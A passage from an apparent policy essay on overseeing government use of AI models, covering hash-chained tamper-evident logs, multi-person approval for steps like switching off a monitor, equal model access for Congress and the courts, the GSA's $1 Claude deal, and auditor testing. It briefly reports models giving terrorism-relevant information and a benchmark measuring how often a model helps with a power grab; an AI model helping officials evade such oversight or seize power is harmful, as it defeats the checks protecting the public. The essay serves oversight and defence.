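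A supplier that builds such refusals into a model without being asked might also lose its Pentagon business. The D.C. Circuit counted restrictions trained into Claude as a way of manipulating the product. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring models to follow the law, because the supplier would then be meeting a government standard.

### Tamper-proof logs and approval by several people

Logs can deter misuse only if the people they might incriminate cannot edit them. An agency can protect a log by including in each entry a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry. If an administrator deletes a prompt about a senator, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. The administrator could recalculate every later fingerprint, so someone outside the agency, such as a judge, would need to keep copies of recent ones. A fingerprint does not reveal the prompt, so the judge would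 not have to hold any secrets.

Foreign spies who obtained the log could learn what an agency is worried about and whom it is investigating, so storing it safely would be expensive. Plotters could also avoid the log by running the model on a different system. And because logs mostly help after the fact, they may not deter people who expect to control the investigators by then.

Amodei's concern about control resting with too few people suggests another remedy, which is to require several people to approve the most dangerous steps. Requiring this for every prompt would make the models almost useless. It would be more practical for rare decisions, such as switching off a monitor or replacing Maven's model with one that refuses less. Troops at a base under missile attack could not wait for approval, so officials would have to approve some defensive uses in advance.

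The signatures would be a weak check if every signer could be fired for refusing. Amodei suggests that oversight may have to involve other branches of government. Judges already have to approve some surveillance, and the same requirement could apply to using a model to compile files on Americans. A congressional veto over individual operations would probably violate the separation of powers, but Congress could pass a law requiring approvals and cut off funding if agencies ignored it.

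### Equal access for Congress and the courts

If agencies use AI to work faster than overseers can follow, Congress and the courts could use AI to keep up. Suppose a Senate committee received 40,000 pages of records about a surveillance program. Ten cleared staff members, each reading 200 pages a day, would need 20 working days to get through them. With a suitable model, they could find every passage about a journalist in an afternoon and check those passages themselves.

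An August 2025 offer shows how difficult it would be to maintain equal access. The General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency, arranged for Anthropic to provide Claude to all three branches of government for $1, although Congress and the judiciary each still had to approve it for its own use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the product as Claude Gov, but GSA (2025) listed Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Legislators and judges were therefore apparently never offered Claude Gov, the version that intelligence agencies used on classified networks.

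The executive branch also controlled the offer. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA responded by ending the deal the same day, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that this made the contracts unavailable to all three branches. Congress and the courts thus lost the offer because of a dispute between the Pentagon and a supplier. They could presumably still have bought Claude themselves, but not on those terms.

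GSA restored the earlier arrangements after Judge Lin's temporary injunction in March. The discounted deal was due to end on 31 October, according to FedScoop, and at least one agency planned to pay for six more months of services it called "vital". It is unclear how many agencies accepted the $1 offer, but FedScoop identified one as the Department of Health and Human Services, which later shut off access.

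Congress and the courts would need their own contracts, budgets, secure computers and enough cleared staff to have independent access. Each additional copy of a powerful model would be another target for thieves, and giving committee staff the same hacking tools as the NSA would create new dangers. Judges would also face a problem if they relied on Claude, which Anthropic makes, while hearing a case about Anthropic. Even with the same model, neither branch would automatically get the executive branch's data, which may be the more important advantage.

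Letting Congress's auditors test the government's models would cost much less than giving every office its own copy. FedScoop reported that the auditors had already found that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. With cleared access to a government-only version, they could send it PowerBench's requests and report how often it helps with a power grab. They would still need the agency's logs to find out whether an official had ever asked the model for such help.
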